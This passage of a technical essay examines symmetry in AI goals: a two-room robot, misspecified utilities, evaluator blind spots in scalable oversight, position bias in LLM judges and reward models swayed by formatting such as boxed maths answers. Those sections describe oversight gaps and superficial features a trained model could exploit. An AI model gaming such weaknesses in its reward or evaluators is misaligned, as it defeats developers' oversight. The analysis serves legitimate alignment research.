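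Suau finds that the choice of training signal can reduce this problem. The advantage function compares the value of an action in a particular state with the average value over all the states that the agent's representation groups together. This gives more weight to unusual combinations of states and actions. In three simple environments, agents trained with the advantage function coped with departures from their usual paths, while agents trained on action values did not. An agent judging its own model should therefore collect data under more than one pattern of behaviour before it concludes that two states are alike.

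### Testing for a difference with a flickering lamp

A careful designer's preference for room a may be some evidence that the rooms differ. We can test for a difference without using the utility function by checking whether the robot predicts its observations better when its world model has two kinds of side room instead of one.

Suppose the robot receives no rewards and its model gives the lamps in both side rooms the same flicker rate. The robot makes ten visits to the side rooms, of 20 steps each. The lamp flickers 2 times in each of five visits and 12 times in each of the other five.

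With a single rate, the best estimate is 70 flickers in 200 steps, or 0.35. The log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the recorded data, is

70 ln 0.35 + 130 ln 0.65 ≈ −129.5.

With two rates, the best estimates are 0.1 and 0.6. The robot doesn't know which room it is in on any visit, so we give each possibility probability 1/2. A visit with k flickers then contributes

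ln [ ½ · 0.1ᵏ · 0.9²⁰⁻ᵏ + ½ · 0.6ᵏ · 0.4²⁰⁻ᵏ ].

This is about −7.19 for k = 2 and −14.15 for k = 12. Five visits of each kind give a total of about −106.7.

The second model improves the log-likelihood by about 22.7, so the data are more than seven billion times as probable under it. This gain far exceeds the penalty for its one extra parameter, which is 1 unit of log-likelihood under Akaike's criterion and ½ ln 200 ≈ 2.6 under the Bayesian information criterion. Under a single rate of 0.35, the probability of 2 or fewer flickers, or of 12 or more, is only about 3% per visit, yet all ten visits were this extreme.

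The comparison shows that there are two kinds of visit, but the rooms might not be the cause. Perhaps both lamps flicker more in the evening. If the rooms are the cause, the two kinds of visit should come in an irregular order, because the robot enters either room at random. Five visits of one kind followed by five of the other would be suspicious, since only 2 of the 252 possible orders look like that. The robot could also stay in one room from morning to night and see whether the flicker rate changes.

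The length of the visits matters even more. If the robot always left after one step, it would see a flicker on 35% of its visits whether both lamps had a rate of 0.35 or one had 0.1 and the other 0.6, so it could never tell the two models apart, however many visits it made. With two steps per visit, the probability of two flickers is about 0.12 if the lamps share one rate and 0.185 if they have different rates. Epstein and Seo's coin tosses resemble the one-step visits, since each person tosses only once. That is why a single probability distribution can't express the worry that the tossers differ, although it can express the possibility that two rooms differ when the robot stays long enough to compare them.

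If the difference does lie in the rooms, the robot should adopt the model with two rates. The swap is then no longer an automorphism, and the robot can tell where it is. Each flicker multiplies the odds that it is in the flickering room by 6, and each step without one divides them by 2.25. Starting from even odds, it will typically be about 95% sure after roughly five steps.

### Which of the two rooms was a

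The robot can now act on its preference for room a, but only if it knows which room is a. The data don't help, because exchanging the two rates leaves the likelihood unchanged, which statisticians call "label switching". A thousand more visits would make the estimates of the two rates more precise, but the robot still couldn't tell which room is a.

The old utility function therefore still has two translations, one favouring the room with the steady lamp and the other the room with the flickering lamp. A robot that chose the wrong translation would spend nearly all its time in the wrong room. It was less likely to do harm when it couldn't tell the rooms apart, because it spent about half its time in each.

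A record that links the label to the lamp would resolve the ambiguity. In the U-Tree example, the rewards provided this link, because the robot received them along with the flickers and could see that they went with the steady lamp. The designer might also remember that a was the room with good light for reading. Even an uncertain memory helps, because if there is an 80% chance that the designer meant the steady room, that room is worth 0.8 per step and the other room is worth 0.2.

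Without any such link, both rooms have an expected utility of 1/2 a step, and a robot that maximises expected utility is indifferent between them. A robot that judges plans by their worst case would hedge by tossing a coin to decide where to settle. It can then expect 1/2 a step whichever room the designer meant, whereas if it settles in the steady room, it gets nothing when the designer meant the other one. Epstein and Seo describe a belief of the same form, in which exactly one toss in a series is biased towards heads and nobody knows which. Someone with this belief prefers to split a bet on tails between two tosses rather than place it all on one.

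This caution can make the robot inconsistent over time. Once the coin has sent it to the steady room, the worst case there is again 0, so it will want to toss the coin again. In *Symmetry or Dynamic Consistency?*, Epstein and Seo (2011) describe a general trade-off between treating experiments symmetrically, being cautious about unknown probabilities and keeping to one's plans. Their earlier paper offers a consistent way of learning from data, but only if each experiment either provides information or affects the payoff, and a visit to a side room does both. The robot could avoid the problem by committing to divide its time evenly between the rooms, but this would give it only about 1/2 per step, no more than it expected before it noticed that the lamps were different.

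## Third explanation: the utility was specified wrongly

It makes sense to work out which room was *a* only if the designer meant to single one out. Perhaps the designer wanted the robot to be in either side room, and typed a 1 into row 2 but forgot row 3. Then the table is wrong, and refining the model will not turn it into a sensible goal. The robot's matrices and utilities look the same whether or not this happened, so evidence of a mistake has to come from the source of the utility.

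### How a symmetric goal becomes lopsided

The simplest cause is a default value. Software that stores utilities in a table usually fills empty rows with 0. If a designer wants twenty identical rooms cleaned but enters utilities for only ten, the robot will treat cleaning the other ten as worthless.

Feedback can have the same effect. In a constructed example, a supervisor with a floor plan rates the robot's visits and gives 1 to each visit to room a, but never happens to watch the robot in room b. A learner estimates the utilities of the two rooms by minimising

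n(u_a − 1)² + λ(u_a² + u_b²),

where n is the number of ratings and the second term keeps the estimates small. The solution is u_a = n/(n + λ) and u_b = 0. With nine ratings and λ = 1, room a is worth 0.9 and room b nothing, and further ratings of room a only widen the gap. This can happen only because the supervisor's ratings refer to the rooms separately. If the learner could attach them only to what the robot sees, both rooms would get the same value.

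A learner can also pick up a feature that merely accompanies the good examples. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) points out such a feature in RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models, which score answers so that developers can use the scores to train other models. In RewardBench's maths problems, the preferred answer always ends in a LaTeX box, and the rejected answer always ends under a heading that reads "Answer". A reward model could do well on these problems by giving boxed answers higher scores.

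A lopsided reward may be deliberate, though. In *Addressing imperfect symmetry*, Abreu, Reis and Lau (2023) discuss a robot that throws a ball with either arm. They say mirror-image throws should earn the same reward, since otherwise the reward would contain an "asymmetric bias". But they also point out that a robot standing in a perfectly symmetric pose can't take its first step if its policy is perfectly symmetric, because it has no reason to lift one foot over the other. A designer might add a small bonus for the left foot to get the robot moving, and we would learn this by asking the designer.

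### Asking the source again

Suppose the designer has a floor plan that shows the two side rooms at opposite ends of the hall. We can ask for the utilities again on a new form that renames the rooms and lists them in random order. We then translate the answers back to the original names and compute the value of a minus the value of b.

If this difference is the sum of a part r due to the room and a part s due to being first on the list, it is r + s when a comes first and r − s when a comes second. Then r is half the sum of the two differences, and s is half the result of subtracting the second from the first.

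| a − b when a is listed first | a − b when a is listed second | r | s | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | The designer means room a |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | The value goes to whatever comes first |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | The original entry was a slip |

If a designer ticked one of the two rooms at random on each form, a second form would match the first half the time, so one match is weak evidence against random ticking. The chance that five more forms would all match the first is 1/32.

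The test requires the designer to have information about the rooms that isn't in the model. If the designer has only the robot's matrices, shuffling the exchangeable rooms produces an identical form, so the designer can't tell which room is which and the answers can't follow a particular room.

We can also show the designer the original utilities, (0, 1, 0), next to the swapped ones, (0, 0, 1), and ask which is right. If the designer picks one and mentions the good light in that room, we know what to add to the model. A designer who can't explain the choice may be attached to a label. If the designer says that both are wrong and that the table should be (0, 1, 1), we have found a mistake. We should offer this third option explicitly, because someone can be indifferent between the first two tables for other reasons. In that case, averaging over the group would be the wrong repair, because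 it would give each room 1/2 where the designer wanted 1. If the model also had, say, a charging station worth 0.7, both rooms would then rank below it instead of above it.

Sometimes the source is no longer available, for instance because the designer has left or the training run is over. We can still check whether the utilities follow some arbitrary feature of the records. If ten of twenty rooms are valuable and they are exactly the first ten recorded, the probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 184,756. This check is convincing only if we know that the order was arbitrary. The designer may have recorded the rooms in their order along a corridor, in which case the first ten are also the ten nearest the entrance.

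### The hand and the button

A person giving feedback may be unable to distinguish two situations, however carefully she answers. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) analyses a small example in which this leaves the agent's goal undetermined unless we assume that the goal is symmetric.

A hand and a button each occupy one square of a two-by-two grid, which gives 16 states. The agent can move the hand left, right, up or down, or it can press. Pressing or moving into a wall leaves the state unchanged. An episode lasts three steps, and its true return is the number of times the agent presses while the hand is on the button. The agent has to infer the return from a human evaluator's feedback.

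The evaluator watches from below, so she can see which column the hand and the button are in but not which row. She sees when the agent presses but doesn't see its other actions, although she can infer a sideways move when the hand changes columns. She treats all sequences of states and actions that would look the same to her as equally likely, and her feedback is the return she expects on that basis.

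The grid has the same eight symmetries as the square room with four corners, and they sort the 16 states into three types. The hand is on the button in four states, next to it in eight and diagonally opposite it in four. Most of the symmetries also exchange the agent's movements, which makes them only relabelling symmetries, so the evaluator's values needn't respect them. Lang and Forré assume that her values do, because she presumably doesn't care which way round the scene is.

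They compare three models of her. In all three, only pressing can earn a reward, but the agent doesn't know in advance where to press.

| Model | What the evaluator distinguishes | Rewards allowed | Unknown rewards | Does her feedback fix the return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | only the types of situation | any reward for pressing | 3 | yes |
| M2 | every state and action | only invariant rewards for pressing | 3 | yes |
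| M3 | every state and action | any reward for pressing | 16 | no |

M1 describes how she thinks. M2 describes her concepts wrongly, but it can represent every return function and feedback pattern that M1 can, so an engineer who doesn't know how she thinks can use M2 instead.

To see why three unknown rewards are few enough, suppose the hand starts diagonally opposite the button. Let the reward for pressing be r₀ on the button, r₁ next to it and r₂ diagonally opposite it.

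1. **The agent presses three times.** The hand never moves, so the evaluator knows that it is diagonally opposite throughout. Her feedback is 3r₂.
2. **The hand moves into the button's column, and the agent presses twice.** After one sideways move the hand must be directly above or below the button. Her feedback is 2r₁.
3. **The hand moves into the button's column, makes another move that she can't see, and the agent presses once.** Three moves would leave the hand in the same column. One takes it onto the button, and the other two push it against a wall. Her feedback is (r₀ + 2r₁)/3.

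If she gives 0, 0 and 1/3, it follows that r₂ = 0, r₁ = 0 and r₀ = 1.

This doesn't work for M3. Suppose two states are top-to-bottom mirror images, with the hand next to the button in both. If we add 1 to the reward for pressing in the first state and subtract 1 from the reward for pressing in the second, the evaluator's feedback stays the same. Every sequence of events has a mirror image that looks the same from below, so whatever she sees, she expects equally many presses in the two states, and the changes cancel.

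The change could also be 5 instead of 1. An agent that can see the rows would then prefer a reward of 5 for pressing next to the button to a reward of 1 for pressing on it. The 16 states form eight such mirror pairs, and her feedback gives no information about the difference between the two states in any pair.

A learner can easily end up with such a reward by accident. Suppose it starts with a random estimate for each of the 16 states and adjusts the estimates step by step to fit the feedback. The feedback depends only on the sum of the two rewards in each pair, so every adjustment changes both estimates by the same amount. The initial random difference between them therefore remains after training.

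So an assumption about symmetry can make up for missing feedback. If the hand started diagonally opposite the button, we wouldn't need all eight symmetries, only the assumption that turning the scene upside down makes no difference. But we can't test that assumption with the evaluator's feedback. If she wanted the agent to press the button only when it was in the top row, her feedback would reveal only the average for the two rows. To test it, we would have to show her the grid from the side as well.

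The example is theoretical and has no human participants. It assumes that we know how the evaluator forms her beliefs, or at least have a model that covers every possibility, and that she reports her expected return exactly. In another of Lang and Forré's examples, an evaluator rates four pieces of code and misses a security vulnerability in one of them, so her ratings are compatible with a reward for vulnerabilities. Adding a fifth piece of code, in which she notices the vulnerability, removes the ambiguity without any assumption about symmetry.

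### Judges that favour a position

Developers often use one language model to judge the answers of others. The judge reads a question and two answers and picks the better one. The order of the answers is usually arbitrary, so we can run the swapped-pair test on thousands of examples by exchanging them. A judge that chooses based on content will pick the same answer in both orders.

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 such judges from nine providers and collected about 541,000 judgments. To measure position bias, they used MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons with expert human verdicts, and presented each pair of answers in both orders. Each answer comes first once, so an unbiased judge should pick the first answer half the time, and the bias is how far a judge's actual rate is from one half.

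| Judge | Position bias |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.002 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 |

Qwen 3 8B favored one of the two answer positions, choosing it about 69% of the time. Norman and colleagues predicted that three models with built-in reasoning would score below 0.05, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro did.

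They also asked the judges the same questions several times. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two most biased judges, had a test–retest reliability above 0.95. As Norman and colleagues point out, a judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly reliable and as biased as possible. Similarly, if we send the robot's designer the same form again and get the same answers, we learn nothing about whether the values follow the rooms or the rows.

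A judge with a low average bias can still give unstable verdicts, because it might favour the first answer on some questions and the second on others. Accuracy can also hide the problem. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) observes that when swapping the answers changes a judge's verdict, one of the two verdicts is correct and the other is wrong, so swapping need not lower overall accuracy. It is therefore better to count contradictions pair by pair. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) did this for long texts and found that GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself on 78.7% of the pairs in one dataset by choosing the same position in both orders. A judge that chose at random would do this only half the time, so randomness alone can't explain the result.

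The bias also varies with the task. In Norman and colleagues' test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a modest bias of 0.041, slightly below GPT-4o-mini's 0.047. On SummEval, a benchmark of text summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) found a much stronger bias in Claude Haiku 4.5 than in GPT-4o-mini. Of Claude Haiku 4.5's 908 order-dependent results, 794 favoured the second position both times and only one favoured the first. We therefore have to test a judge on the kind of material it will score to produce a reward.

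### Reward models and rewording

Wording is harder to test than order, because two versions of a text rarely mean exactly the same thing. Wu and colleagues therefore changed both answers to a question in the same way and checked whether the reward model's ranking of them stayed the same. If quotation marks make one answer slightly worse, they should do the same to the other, so the ranking should not change.

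They applied 28 changes to questions and answers from RewardBench and tested ten of the highest-scoring reward models. Some changes were mechanical, such as putting ten quotation marks on either side of a text. Others imitated ordinary noise, such as typos and paraphrases by another language model. A third group was specific to a subject; in code, for example, they renamed the variables or added the comment "# bad" after every line.

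Swapping the two formats for the maths problems, so that the wrong answer was in the box and the right answer was under the heading, lowered one model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%. This directly tests whether a value follows an arbitrary feature. A model that looked only at the format would have got nearly everything wrong after the swap, so this one must have relied mostly on content, but the swap still reversed many of its verdicts.

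The other changes also caused large drops in accuracy, often to below the 50% that guessing would achieve. Among the seven models that output a score, the one with the highest original accuracy no longer ranked first with 18 of the 28 changes. Not all of these results are proof of error, because some changes were deliberately misleading and Wu and colleagues had no guarantee that every paraphrase kept the original meaning, although they checked a small sample by hand.

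They then trained a reward model to give an answer y and its paraphrase ỹ similar scores, by minimising

(RM(x, y) − s)² + α(RM(x, y) − RM(x, ỹ))²,

where x is the question, s is the score a human gave the answer, and α, which they set to 10, determines how heavily a difference counts. For a pair consisting of an answer and its paraphrase, the second term penalises the asymmetric part of the reward.

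| Questions | Ordinary training: original → changed | With the penalty: original → changed |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% → 54.1% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

The penalty made the reward model less sensitive to all kinds of changes, although paraphrases were the only changes in its training data. It lowered accuracy somewhat on the original questions, and on the safety questions it lowered accuracy on the changed versions too. Wu and colleagues also generated 64 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward, or trained a model on answers chosen this way. Another language model, acting as judge, preferred the results of the penalised reward model in up to 59% of cases. This is weaker evidence than the accuracy figures because such judges can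 be unreliable.

### The disease problem

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether a similar inconsistency in people is an error. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked 152 people to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. The first would save 200 people. The second had a 1/3 probability of saving all 600 and a 2/3 probability of saving nobody. Most people (72%) chose the first programme.

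Another group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while under the second there was a 1/3 probability that nobody would die and a 2/3 probability that all 600 would. These are the same two programmes, but this time most people chose the gamble. Researchers have repeated the experiment many times and regard the reversal as robust. However, *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* reports that framing effects on risk preferences change when the probabilities are low or when the problem gives percentages of lives instead of numbers.

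If people's choices depend on which of two equivalent descriptions they read, their preferences seem to contain the same kind of error as a reward for boxed answers. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, reply that logically equivalent descriptions can give the listener different information. Speakers don't choose their words at random, so the choice of words can be evidence about what the speaker knows or thinks. Two descriptions are "information equivalent" only if the choice between them supports no inference relevant to the decision, and it is irrational to respond to them differently only in that case.

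In one of their experiments, participants rolled a six-sided die six times and described the result. For some, the die had one black side and five white ones, and for others the colors were reversed. When black and white each came up three times, 83% of the first group described the result by the number of black rolls, but only 36% of the second group did. People tend to mention whatever is more common than they expected. Listeners seem to know this. Participants who poured water from a full glass into an empty one were more likely to hand over the glass that had started full when the experimenter asked for a "half-empty" one.

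Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, extend the idea to the disease problem. They gave participants a complete description of both programmes, asked which they preferred, and then had them describe the programmes to a committee. Of those who preferred the certain outcome, 81% described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. Suppose a listener initially thinks the speaker is equally likely to prefer either programme. Hearing "saved" should raise the probability that the speaker prefers the certain outcome to 0.81/(0.81 + 0.48) ≈ 63%, and hearing "die" should lower it to 0.19/(0.19 + 0.52) ≈ 27%. If the speaker is well informed, the listener has some reason to choose the programme the speaker seems to prefer.

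This doesn't settle the case of the disease problem. When participants described the gamble, they usually mentioned both the chance that people would be saved and the chance that they would die, whereas Tversky and Kahneman's versions each mention only one. Sher and McKenzie say they don't know how much information leaks in problems of this kind.

*How syntax promotes stereotypes* (Holmes, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent evidence for the general mechanism, from two preregistered experiments with 1,593 participants. In the first, people read a report that girls do just as well as boys at maths, or that boys do just as well as girls, and then said which group had more natural ability. Among the 29% who didn't mention these sentences as an influence on their judgment, 77% chose boys after reading that girls do just as well as boys, and 35% did after reading the reverse. The people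 who were best at working out what such sentences imply about a writer's beliefs were also more likely to follow the implication. This suggests that the effect comes from understanding language well, but it doesn't show that the conclusion is justified, because a writer's stereotype is poor evidence about ability in maths.

David Mandel's explanation is that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200". On this reading, the certain outcome is better than the gamble in the first version, because more than 200 people might survive, and worse in the second, because more than 400 might die. People who choose the certain outcome in the first version and the gamble in the second would then be making the right choice both times, and the two versions would not be equivalent.

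In an experiment published in 2014, Mandel gave 147 participants a similar problem about 600 people in a war zone and then asked how they had understood the numbers. When the description left out half of the outcome, 64% said "at least" and 30% said "exactly". The framing effect appeared in the first group but not the second. But the second group can't have contained more than about 44 people, so even a difference of 25 percentage points between the versions could easily have gone undetected. People may also have adjusted their reading to fit the choice they had just made.

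A better test is to write "at least" or "exactly" into the problem. Mandel did this in another experiment, with 228 participants, and found that the framing effect depended on which one the description used. His explanation is still disputed, because Data Colada, a blog that re-examines published research, has questioned whether the effect is just a linguistic artefact.

These explanations resemble the ones for the robot's preference. The preference is at fault if Tversky and Kahneman are right, but if Sher and McKenzie or Mandel are right, the experimenters' description of the choice leaves out a distinction that the participants made. The disease problem is only an analogue of a model symmetry, though, because an automorphism exchanges two states of a model, while the two versions of the problem describe the same state in different words. We could include the words in the state, so that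 "200 survive, and I heard 'saved'" and "200 survive, and I heard 'die'" become two states. But the participant can tell these apart by what she hears, so exchanging them violates AP = A, and they aren't exchangeable in the strict sense.

The experiment can be improved to address both objections. To rule out Mandel's reading, the experimenter can state the whole outcome, "exactly 200 people will be saved and exactly 400 will die", and vary only which half comes first. To rule out leakage, the experimenter can toss a coin in front of the participants to decide which version they read. The wording then carries no information about anyone's opinion, so if people still reverse their choices, leakage can't be the reason.

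We should take the same precaution with the robot's designer, who may have listed the more important room first. A preference for the first row could then reflect something the designer knows. Once we shuffle the rows ourselves, their order gives no information about the rooms, so if the preference is still for the first row, it is a mistake.

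## Averaging a utility over symmetric states, and where that fails

When shuffling the rows shows that a preference is a mistake, we still have to choose utilities to replace the faulty ones. The standard repair is the group average, which would give each side room a utility of 1/2. We can compute it without consulting the designer, but it often isn't what the designer wanted.

### What averaging changes

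If we give both rooms the same utility x, the sum of the squared changes is (1 − x)² + x², which is lowest at x = 1/2, so the average is the smallest repair by least squares. The sum of the absolute changes is 1 for every x between 0 and 1, so by that measure all these repairs are equally small. If we count the entries changed, the average is a larger repair than setting both rooms to 1 or both to 0, because it changes two entries instead of one.

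In a larger orbit, these three measures favour the mean, the median and the most common value, respectively. Suppose a designer wants twenty identical rooms to be worth 1 each but misses one, which keeps its default value of 0. The mean is 0.95, while the median and the most common value are both 1. The mean is sensible when each entry is a noisy estimate of the same true value, because the errors tend to cancel. But the 0 in the missed row isn't an estimate of anything, and averaging lets it lower the value of every room. (The median has limits too. If the designer had missed eleven rooms, it would be 0.)

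As long as the robot's belief is symmetric, the original utility function and its group average rank all policies in the same order, so averaging won't correct a bad choice caused by a typing error. Suppose again that the designer wants the robot in either side room but enters a 1 for room a only, and that a charging station is worth 0.7. The table shows where the robot settles.

| Utilities of a and b | Robot can't tell the rooms apart | Robot can tell the rooms apart |
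|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 (as typed) | charging station | room a |
| 1/2 and 1/2 (averaged) | charging station | charging station |
| 1 and 1 (as intended) | a side room | a side room |

The designer values either side room at 1 per step and the charging station at 0.7. Averaging gains nothing if the robot can't tell the rooms apart. If it can, averaging loses 0.3 per step compared with leaving the error alone.

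Averaging is the right repair when the designer meant exactly one of the rooms and nobody can find out which, since each room is then equally likely to be the one the designer meant. If we don't know whether the designer meant both rooms or only one, we can weight the two possibilities by their probabilities. Let q be the probability that the designer meant both. A side room is then worth q + (1 − q)/2 = (1 + q)/2, so the robot should prefer it to the charging station if q is above 0.4.

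### What a learner gains from symmetry

One attraction of averaging is that tasks with invariant rewards are easier to learn. Mazouz, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning*, estimate how much easier. They start from a known result about tasks that come in episodes of H steps. With probability at least 1 − δ, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of episodes in which the learner's policy falls short of the best one by more than ε is at most of the order of

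(H² C |S| |A| / ε²) ln(1/δ).

Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and C is the largest number of states to which one action can lead. If the learner treats each orbit as a single item, |S|, |A| and C each shrink by the size of the corresponding orbits. On a ring of N places with rotational symmetry, only the number of states shrinks, so the bound falls by a factor of N. (Dividing by the orbit size is exact only if all orbits are equally large. The two-room model has orbits of sizes 1 and 2, and shrinks from three states to two.)

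Mazouz and colleagues then compared a learner that used the rotations with one that didn't, averaging over ten runs.

| Places on the ring | Steps needed without symmetry | Steps needed with symmetry |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 281 | 290 |
| 20 | 1,444 | 617 |
| 35 | 6,207 | 1,351 |
| 40 | 177,334 | 2,157 |

Symmetry didn't help on the smallest ring. On the largest, the ordinary learner needed 82 times as many steps as the learner that used symmetry, but on a ring with 35 places it needed only 4.6 times as many, so the factor of N is a poor guide to the saving. On a 5 × 5 Rubik's cube, the ordinary learner succeeded 43% of the time, and two learners that used symmetry succeeded 81% and 84% of the time.

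All of this assumes that the reward is invariant. In the framework of Mazouz and colleagues, a state records what is at each place as well as where the agent is. A reward for reaching a marked place is therefore invariant, because rotating the state also rotates the mark, but a reward for being at place 1 of 40 identical places is not. Averaging that reward would make every place worth 1/40 and every policy equally good. The agent would learn the averaged task very quickly because any policy would already be optimal, so faster learning is not evidence that averaging was the right repair.

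### Averaging in a lopsided environment

Averaging causes a different problem when the environment is only partly symmetric. Chang and colleagues construct a symmetric version of such an environment by averaging its rewards and dynamics. Each symmetry g sends state s to gs and action a to ga. The averaged reward is the mean of R(gs, ga) over all symmetries, and the averaged transition probability is the mean of T(gs′ | gs, ga). The reward discrepancy ε_R is the absolute difference between the original and averaged rewards. The transition discrepancy ε_T is the total variation distance between the original and averaged transition probabilities.

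The earlier bound for errors in the transitions is a special case of a bound that covers both discrepancies. Suppose every reward is at most 1 in absolute value, so every value is at most 1/(1 − γ) in absolute value.

1. **One step.** If the agent plans one step ahead in the averaged environment instead of the original one, the reward is off by at most ε_R. The expected value of the next state is off by at most 2ε_T/(1 − γ), which the agent discounts by γ.
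2. **All steps.** If e is the largest difference between the optimal values, e is at most the one-step error plus γe, because the same mistake can recur from the next state on. Solving for e gives

e ≤ [ε_R + 2γε_T/(1 − γ)] / (1 − γ),

with the largest discrepancies found anywhere.

With γ = 0.9, a reward discrepancy of 0.1 allows an error of 0.1/0.1 = 1. A transition discrepancy of 0.05 allows 2 × 0.9 × 0.05 × 10/0.1 = 9, when the highest possible value is 10. Errors in the transitions matter more because a wrong reward costs its own size at each step, while a wrong transition can put the agent somewhere with a much worse future. (If rewards are never negative, values range from 0 to 10 instead of from −10 to 10, and the second figure halves to 4.5.)

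The reward part of the bound can be exact. For the robot that can see which side room it is in, the reward discrepancy is 1/2, so this part of the bound allows an error of 5. Averaging lowers the value of staying in room a by exactly that amount, from 10 to 5.

### Which of the two discrepancies is positive

The two discrepancies point to different sources of asymmetry. In a constructed example, a robot moves around a square grid that has four rotational symmetries, apart from one obstacle. The averaged environment has an obstacle in each of four matching cells, and each blocks the robot a quarter of the time. The transition discrepancy is 3/4 for a move into the real obstacle and 1/4 for a move into any of the other three cells. This asymmetry does not need repair because it comes from a real obstacle.

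If we replace the obstacle with a cell that the robot can enter for a penalty of 0.5, the transition discrepancy is zero everywhere, while the reward discrepancy is 0.375 at that cell and 0.125 at the other three. Whoever or whatever set the penalty may have done so because of a wet floor that the model doesn't represent, or by mistake. If the floor is wet, averaging is harmful, because it lowers the wet cell's penalty to 0.125 and gives the three dry cells the same penalty. The robot can see its position on the grid, so the rotations are only relabelling symmetries and the penalty isn't suspicious in itself.

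When both discrepancies are positive, it helps to check whether they occur in the same cells. A penalty next to an obstacle may reflect the collision risk already in the model, but a penalty on the far side of the grid needs another explanation.

Chang and colleagues want a learner to exploit symmetry only where it holds. Their detector, described earlier, flags a state and action when the disagreement between its two predictions is more than a chosen number of standard deviations above the running average. On grids with many obstacles, it instead flags a fixed share of each batch, taking the largest disagreements. A separate network learns from these flags when to switch from a symmetric estimate of the value to an unconstrained one. If it switched wherever the symmetry failed, the bound on the error would be zero.

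For tasks with asymmetric rewards, the two predictors also estimate the reward, and the detector adds the two disagreements. The sum is enough to decide whether to rely on the symmetry, but anyone examining a goal should keep the two disagreements separate. A flag is also weak evidence by itself, because the detector flags a fixed share of each batch even if all the disagreements are tiny.

They tested the method on a 15 × 15 grid with up to 40 fixed obstacles, with five runs of 100,000 steps per setting. The agent received 1 for reaching the goal and lost 0.01 per step. Without obstacles, the method did as well as a strictly symmetric learner. The strictly symmetric learner fell behind rapidly as the number of obstacles grew, while the new method did best throughout. The new method also did best when half of the 10 or 30 obstacles were made passable with a penalty of 0.5, but this test doesn't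 isolate the effect of an asymmetric reward because the other half still blocked the agent.

Results for simulated robots were more mixed. The new method clearly did best with a four-legged robot, but an ordinary learner did slightly better with a one-legged hopper. The strictly symmetric learner did better than the new method with a swimming robot whose symmetry was nearly exact. On a robot arm that had to match both a position and an orientation, the strictly symmetric learner became unstable or failed, while the new method stayed stable and got the best returns. Chang and colleagues plot the returns without tabulating them, so the size of these advantages is hard to state.

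### An endless corridor

Every goal averaged so far has had finitely many exchangeable states, but averaging can make a goal vanish when there are infinitely many. In another constructed example, a corridor has one place for every integer. All the places look alike, and the agent can stay, move left or move right. Shifting the corridor by any number of places is a strict symmetry, so all the places form a single orbit. Suppose the agent values place 0 at 1 and every other place at 0. If we average over N different shifts, N places get a utility of 1/N and the rest get 0. As N grows, the utility of every place approaches 0.

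On a ring of N identical places, the average is also 1/N, but an agent with a symmetric belief loses nothing by averaging, since it expects 1/N per step whatever it does. In the endless corridor, no belief can be symmetric. If all places had the same probability, the total would be zero or infinite instead of 1. The agent therefore has to consider some places more likely than others, and the proof that an asymmetric utility doesn't affect its choices no longer applies. An agent that is fairly sure it is at place 3 has a reason to move three places to the left.

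For some utility functions, the average depends on the order in which we take the shifts. Suppose every place from 0 onwards is worth 1 and every earlier place is worth 0. As we average over more shifts in one direction, the averaged utility of every place approaches 1. If we use shifts in the other direction, it approaches 0, and if we take equally many in each direction, it approaches 1/2.

### Shifting people's welfare by one place

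The same pattern of ones and zeros creates a conflict between moral principles if the numbers stand for people's welfare. Suppose one person lives at each place, with welfare 1 from place 0 onwards and welfare 0 before it. If all the welfare levels move one place to the left, the person at place −1 goes from 0 to 1, and nobody else's welfare changes.

The new world makes some people better off and no one worse off, so a ranking that favors such improvements must place it above the old one. But the new world is also a shifted copy of the old one, so a ranking that treats shifted copies as equally good must rank the two equally. No ranking can satisfy both principles. Goodman and Lederman (2024), in *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance*, call the first principle Strong Pareto and the second, extended to every rearrangement of people's welfare,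 Anonymity. They credit Luc Van Liedekerke with showing in 1995 that the two are inconsistent. The conflict can't arise in a finite population, because rearranging the welfare levels leaves the total unchanged and so can't help one person without hurting another.

We could keep Anonymity and give up Strong Pareto, but then it would make no difference whether one person in ten was well off or nine in ten, because any world with infinitely many people at 1 and infinitely many at 0 is a rearrangement of any other such world. Bostrom (2011), in *Infinite Ethics*, describes a similar threat of "paralysis". If the world contains infinitely many happy and sad people, several popular moral theories seem to imply that what we do is always ethically indifferent.

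Goodman and Lederman weaken Anonymity instead. Their principle of Permutation Invariance requires only that if one world is at least as good as another, this remains true when we rearrange both worlds in the same way. A ranking may then place the shifted world above the original, as long as it also places the twice-shifted world above the once-shifted one, and so on. They argue that this is impartial enough, since a ranking that compares worlds only by Strong Pareto gives nobody special treatment but still violates Anonymity.

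The two-room robot had no such middle position, because repeating a permutation of finitely many states eventually returns every state to its original place, while repeating a shift never does.

### Worlds that no impartial ranking can compare

Permutation Invariance and Strong Pareto are consistent with each other, but together they rule out a complete ranking. An example uses three worlds in which each person has welfare 1 or 0. In E, the people at even places have 1. In O, the people at odd places have 1. In F, only the people at multiples of 4 have 1.

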